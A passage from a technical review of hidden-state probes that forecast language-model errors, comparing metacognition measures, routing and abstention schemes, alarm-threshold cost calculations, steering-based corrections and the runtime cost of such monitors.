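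Two-choice tasks also keep efficiency below 1, a limit that Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*. An observer who believes that a chosen option is probably wrong should switch to the other, so confidence in a sensible choice never falls below 50 percent. Confidence is then most informative when the observer is certain about some questions and purely guesses on the rest. An observer with 70 percent accuracy would be certain about 40 percent of the questions and guess on 60 percent. The guesses leave an average of 0.6 of the initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty per question, so efficiency can't exceed 0.32. With 90 percent accuracy, the limit is 0.57.

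Meyen and colleagues propose dividing the information by the largest amount possible at the observed accuracy. In one of their examples, with 70 percent accuracy, confidence supplies 0.14 of a possible 0.28 bits, so their measure gives 0.50, while dividing by H(correct) gives 0.16. They caution that accuracy can still affect estimates of the new measure. The 50 percent minimum for confidence doesn't apply to open questions, where a model can be almost sure that its answer is wrong without having a better one.

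### The case for meta-d' on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean defend meta-d' for the kind of task it was designed for. They had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 classify sentences as positive or negative, classify them as spoken or written, and detect whether someone had deleted a "the". Each task has two categories and a known right answer, so d' measures the decisions and meta-d' the confidence ratings, which the models gave on a five-point scale. Every estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences.

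The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative, but always less so than the decisions allowed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, Type 2 AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but the M-ratio didn't. Type 2 AUROC largely followed d', with a rank correlation of 0.9 across models and tasks. Someone who looked only at AUROC might conclude that GPT-5 judges its own answers better on one task than on another, when the main difference is how well it does the task.

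The two measures can give opposite rankings. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek had on positive and negative ones, but a lower Type 2 AUROC. Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison, which changes both the model and the task, to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC mostly led to the same conclusions as the M-ratio.

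Their argument for adjusting for d' is strongest for a researcher who wants to know whether a model makes full use of its evidence when it rates its confidence. An operator who wants to catch errors has less reason to adjust, because better separation between right and wrong answers helps the operator even when it comes from an easier task.

Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that the M-ratio is also not completely independent of task performance or of a general tendency toward high confidence. They do not recommend it for every task. They note that researchers can apply it to open questions by relabeling answers as correct or incorrect, but that this may violate its assumptions. Cacioli makes the same point in the third version of the study.

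### Choosing a measure for a hidden-state monitor

For a two-choice task, a developer can compute the M-ratio by using the probe's scores as confidence ratings and calculating d' from the model's answers. This helps compare tasks of different difficulty. The ratio describes the probe and the model together, because the probe learned from graded answers and may pick up information that the model didn't use. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges itself well.

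The M-ratio is unusable when the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question, so its d' was 0 and its M-ratio would be undefined, even though the probe worked well. The developer should always report AUROC and leave out the M-ratio when d' is near zero. The Python package from Ranjan and colleagues computes both, along with 15 other measures of metacognition, but only for two-choice tasks.

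Multiple-choice questions can sometimes be converted into two-option questions before efficiency is estimated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this. The estimate then applies to the two-option version, which may be easier than the original.

For open-ended factual questions, the main measure should be AUROC, reported with the error rate. Normalized information is also useful if the developer wants to know how much uncertainty the monitor removes, but comparisons require similar error rates or a recalculation at a common error rate. The M-ratio is unsuitable for these questions, even if a program returns a plausible value.

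If a task asks the model whether a supplied passage supports a statement, the task has two categories, and the M-ratio is valid as long as the labels record whether the passage supports the statement, not whether the statement is true. If the model instead writes a summary or a free-form answer from the passage, the developer should use AUROC, with unfaithful outputs as the bad cases. If the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge in only some prompts, those prompts need a separate AUROC.

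## Acting on the forecast: routing, abstention and the cost of alarms

A forecast helps users only if the operator acts on it. The operator can abstain, as in Cacioli's test, or route the question to a stronger model. Some researchers have instead tried to correct the answer by changing the hidden states. The claim that this works needs its own evidence, because a probe can predict an error without showing how to fix it.

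### A router that works while the model answers

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, propose a router that returns answers to confident questions at once and sends doubtful ones to a stronger model. (They first called the method HALT. It is unrelated to the probe of the same name in the benchmark audit described earlier.)

The default model starts answering every question while a probe uses the question's hidden states at one middle layer to estimate the chance that the answer will be correct. The two can run in parallel because these hidden states exist before the first word of the answer. If the estimated chance is high, the user gets the answer with no added delay. If it is low, the router drops the answer and sends the question to a stronger model. The dropped answer wastes less time than it takes to generate one token, but the user still has to wait for the stronger model.

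The probe is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on one answer per question, with GPT-4o as the judge. The questions came without documents, so the errors are factual.

They put the probe's computation at under 0.1 percent of that for one token, which looks too low. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a probe of this size uses about 0.06 to 0.4 percent as much per token as a 7-billion-parameter model. The probe has to process every token of the question, so for a 20-token question it uses between 1 and 9 percent of the computation for generating one token, which is still very little compared with a whole answer.

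The table gives three AUROCs per cell: the probe reading only the question, the probe also reading the answer, and the best earlier method.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.821 / 0.890 / 0.812 | 0.799 / 0.838 / 0.776 | 0.808 / 0.828 / 0.801 | 0.712 / 0.779 / 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 / 0.940 / 0.865 | 0.833 / 0.884 / 0.858 | 0.840 / 0.877 / 0.807 | 0.822 / 0.871 / 0.811 |
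| Gemma-3-4B | 0.839 / 0.888 / 0.765 | 0.830 / 0.860 / 0.858 | 0.796 / 0.831 / 0.768 | 0.747 / 0.759 / 0.777 |

The paper's main claim is that its probe has the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations, but that counts the version that reads the answer. The question-only version, which the router needs, beats every earlier method in 8. The largest reported gain, 13 points for Qwen on Natural Questions, is over HaloScope, an earlier hidden-state detector, when HaloScope also reads only the question. When HaloScope can read the answer, it beats the question-only probe there. The count of 8 is also uncertain, because HaloScope's answer-reading scores for Qwen and Gemma are identical on two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

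When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained the question-only probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUROCs for Qwen were between 0.72 and 0.88. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes transferred much less well, perhaps because their datasets had less in common. Three of the four datasets Bhatnagar and colleagues used consist of short factual questions.

Bhatnagar and colleagues measured only how accuracy changes when Qwen withholds its least confident answers to trivia questions. They never ran the router with a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 85.7 percent on all questions to 91.6 percent with a fifth of the answers withheld and 95.6 percent with two fifths withheld. But their table of labels lists Qwen's accuracy on the same dataset as 56.7 percent. If that is right, even a perfect probe could reach only 71 percent by withholding a fifth of the answers. The two sets of figures cannot describe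 the same answers, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Routing between models with different prices

Lugoloobi and colleagues did test routing, in an offline experiment on mathematics problems. Their pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own probe. The router picks the model i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the forecast chance of success, ĉᵢ is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, and a cheap model (cost 0.1) competes with an expensive one (cost 1) that has a 90 percent chance of success. The expensive model's value is 0.70. The cheap model wins if its own chance is 80 percent (0.78) and loses if it is 50 percent (0.48).

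On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92 percent accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70 percent lower cost. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, it matched the best accuracy, 93.3 percent, for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On the easier GSM8K problems, it chose a 7-billion-parameter model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at a seventh of the cost. An operator could have saved as much on GSM8K without forecasts for individual questions by using that model throughout.

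These savings are probably somewhat overstated. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried many values of λ on the test problems, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. Each forecast also requires the model it is about to process the prompt, but the main comparison counts only the price of output.

### Where to put the threshold

A router with two models needs a threshold, and the best one depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a prompt's output will be bad with probability r. Staying silent has an expected cost of r times the cost of a miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − r times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

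r / (1 − r) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The odds on the left equal the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the monitor's score is among bad outputs than among good ones. The operator should therefore raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In a router, a false alarm triggers an unnecessary call to the stronger model. Suppose that call costs 4 cents, a wrong answer costs the operator $1, and the stronger model fixes 84 percent of the errors it receives. Catching an error then saves 84 − 4 = 80 cents on average, so a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm.

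If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the best criterion c is ln(right-hand side)/d'. For the monitor with a d' of 1.19 and a base rate of 2 percent, the right-hand side is 49/20 = 2.45 and the best c is about 0.75. At that criterion, the monitor catches 44 percent of bad outputs and raises false alarms on 9 percent of good ones. At a 30 percent base rate, the right-hand side is 0.12 and the best c is about −1.8. The monitor then catches 99 percent of bad outputs but raises false alarms on 89 percent of good ones.

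If the forecasts are calibrated for the prompts encountered in use, the operator raises an alarm whenever the forecast risk is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent, regardless of the base rate.

The stronger model's abilities matter as much as the monitor's. If the stronger model fixed only 25 percent of errors, a miss would be about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a 2 percent base rate, the best c would rise to about 1.9, and the monitor would catch only a tenth of the bad outputs. This is a particular risk with a monitor that responds to question difficulty, because the stronger model may fail on the same questions.

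### A threshold tuned on a balanced benchmark

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of good and bad outputs. A developer who tunes the threshold for accuracy on such a benchmark will choose c = 0. One who minimizes total loss, counting a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, will choose c = −2.5. The table shows the results when the operator uses these thresholds unchanged on 10,000 prompts. Losses are in units of one false alarm, rounded to the nearest hundred.

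| Policy | H | F | Cost at 2% base rate | Cost at 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 60,000 |
| Always raise an alarm | 1 | 1 | 9,800 | 7,000 |
| Most accurate on the balanced benchmark (c = 0) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3,800 | 18,500 |
| Lowest cost on the balanced benchmark (c = −2.5) | 0.999 | 0.97 | 9,500 | 6,900 |
| Best for 2% (c = 0.75) | 0.44 | 0.09 | 3,100 | 34,400 |
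| Best for 30% (c = −1.8) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 8,700 | 6,700 |

At a 2 percent base rate, the threshold tuned for accuracy saves only 5 percent compared with having no monitor, while the best threshold saves 22 percent. The threshold tuned for cost raises an alarm on nearly every prompt and costs more than twice as much as having no monitor, because the developer tuned it with the right costs but the wrong base rate.

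At 30 percent, the threshold tuned for accuracy costs almost three times as much as the best one. But the best threshold saves only 4 percent compared with sending every question to the stronger model, so the operator could do without the monitor.

Google DeepMind set the threshold for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5 (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These weights apply to error rates, so they reflect both how harmful each error is and how common attacks are. They put the threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 50/5 = 10. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, that threshold would be right for a miss about 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

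Kramár and colleagues also tested a system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8 percent of prompts sent to Gemini, the system had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. A hallucination monitor could send its intermediate scores to a fact-checking model in the same way, so that fewer false alarms reach the user.

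False alarms also add up over a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds on whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 5 percent per prompt would produce at least one in 64 percent of harmless 20-prompt sessions.

### Correcting the answer by changing hidden states

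An early attempt at correction reported success. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, trained one network to forecast factual errors from the prompt and a second, g, to act on the alarm. The second network reads h, the hidden state of the last prompt token, and adds a vector to it before the model starts its answer:

h̃ = h + g(h)

To train g, the researchers took questions the model had answered wrongly and recorded the hidden state after the prompt and the correct answer. The network learned to move h toward that state, and to leave h unchanged for questions the model had answered correctly.

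GPT-4o then compared the adjusted answers with the originals on Natural Questions. The basic version of g won at least 60 percent of the comparisons for every model. The paper describes the adjusted outputs as 34.4 percent more factual, but that figure is the average gap between the two win rates, not the share of errors the method fixed. Counting correct answers before and after the change would have been a more direct test.

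Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried a simpler change on the seven models whose probe results appear earlier. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

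Roy and colleagues used the same direction for every question, so it could not supply the missing fact, because naming the Best Actor of 1968 requires different information from naming a capital city. A fixed direction can help only if the model already has the right answer and something general keeps the model from giving it. The vector g(h) depends on the question, so in principle it can also add information specific to that question. The two methods also have different standards of success, since an adjusted answer can win a comparison without being correct.

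The lack of any corrections is also a little suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B got nearly 200 of the 500 questions wrong, and Roy and colleagues report zero corrections even when the models sampled their answers. Sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones, even if the steering has no effect. The result is therefore good evidence against this intervention only if the steering and the scoring both worked as intended. Counting how many answers changed at all would help check this.

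A fixed direction may work better for unfaithful outputs. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that moving hidden states along a probe's direction changed how often a model made statements that the supplied text did not support. In that task the prompt contains the right information, so the same shift toward relying on the text could help with every question.

Developers can also use probes to train the model. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained probes to find factual claims in long answers, classify them as true or false, and judge whether the model's later corrections succeeded. It then used the probes' outputs as a reward during training. The probes are applied to text that the model has already written, so the method does not act on a forecast.

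Until a correction method has worked on the operator's own model, an alarm should trigger abstention, retrieval or a switch to another model, as Roy and colleagues recommend.

### What a monitor costs to run

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on Llama-2-7B. Generating an answer took 4.33 seconds on average, and the probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, at most 0.15 percent of that time. The fastest probe had an AUROC of 0.744 on test data, and the probe with the highest AUROC (0.858) took 3.6 milliseconds.

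These probes do not make forecasts, because they read the hidden states of the answer, at all 32 layers. A probe that reads one layer of the prompt has much less to process. Each reported total is the same average generation time plus that probe's own time, so the totals would not show whether saving the hidden states, about 24 megabytes per answer, slows the model down.

*FACTCHECKMATE* reports that the forecast and the correction together add 3.16 seconds over 400 prompts. That is about 8 milliseconds per prompt, or between 1 and 2 percent of the total time.

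Running probes in a busy service adds other delays. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free software library that runs probes while a model serves users. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token to GPT-2 on a laptop processor, about 2.7 percent of the time per token. The paper gives no timings for graphics processors, where tokens take less time and the probes' share would be larger. Busy services usually process many users' requests together, so if the software waits for one probe, every request in the batch waits. A forecast has to run only once per prompt, which limits both delays.

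Each alarm triggers a call to the stronger model, so handling the alarms is likely to cost far more than running the probe. At a 2 percent base rate and the best threshold, the monitor in the worked example raises about 960 alarms on 10,000 prompts, and about 870 of them are false.

### Monitors in live use

No developer appears to have published a 2026 account of a live product that forecasts hallucinations from hidden states. The closest case comes from Kramár and colleagues, who report that Google has put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Like a forecast, those probes read the prompt, but they classify the user's request and do not predict whether the answer will be wrong.

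vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, uses separate text classifiers in a hallucination checker designed for live services. One classifier first decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking, so that the system does not check a poem for unsupported claims. Checking an answer against retrieved documents then takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of text and 365 milliseconds for 16,000. This is much slower than the hidden-state probes, but a text classifier does not need access to the model's internals.
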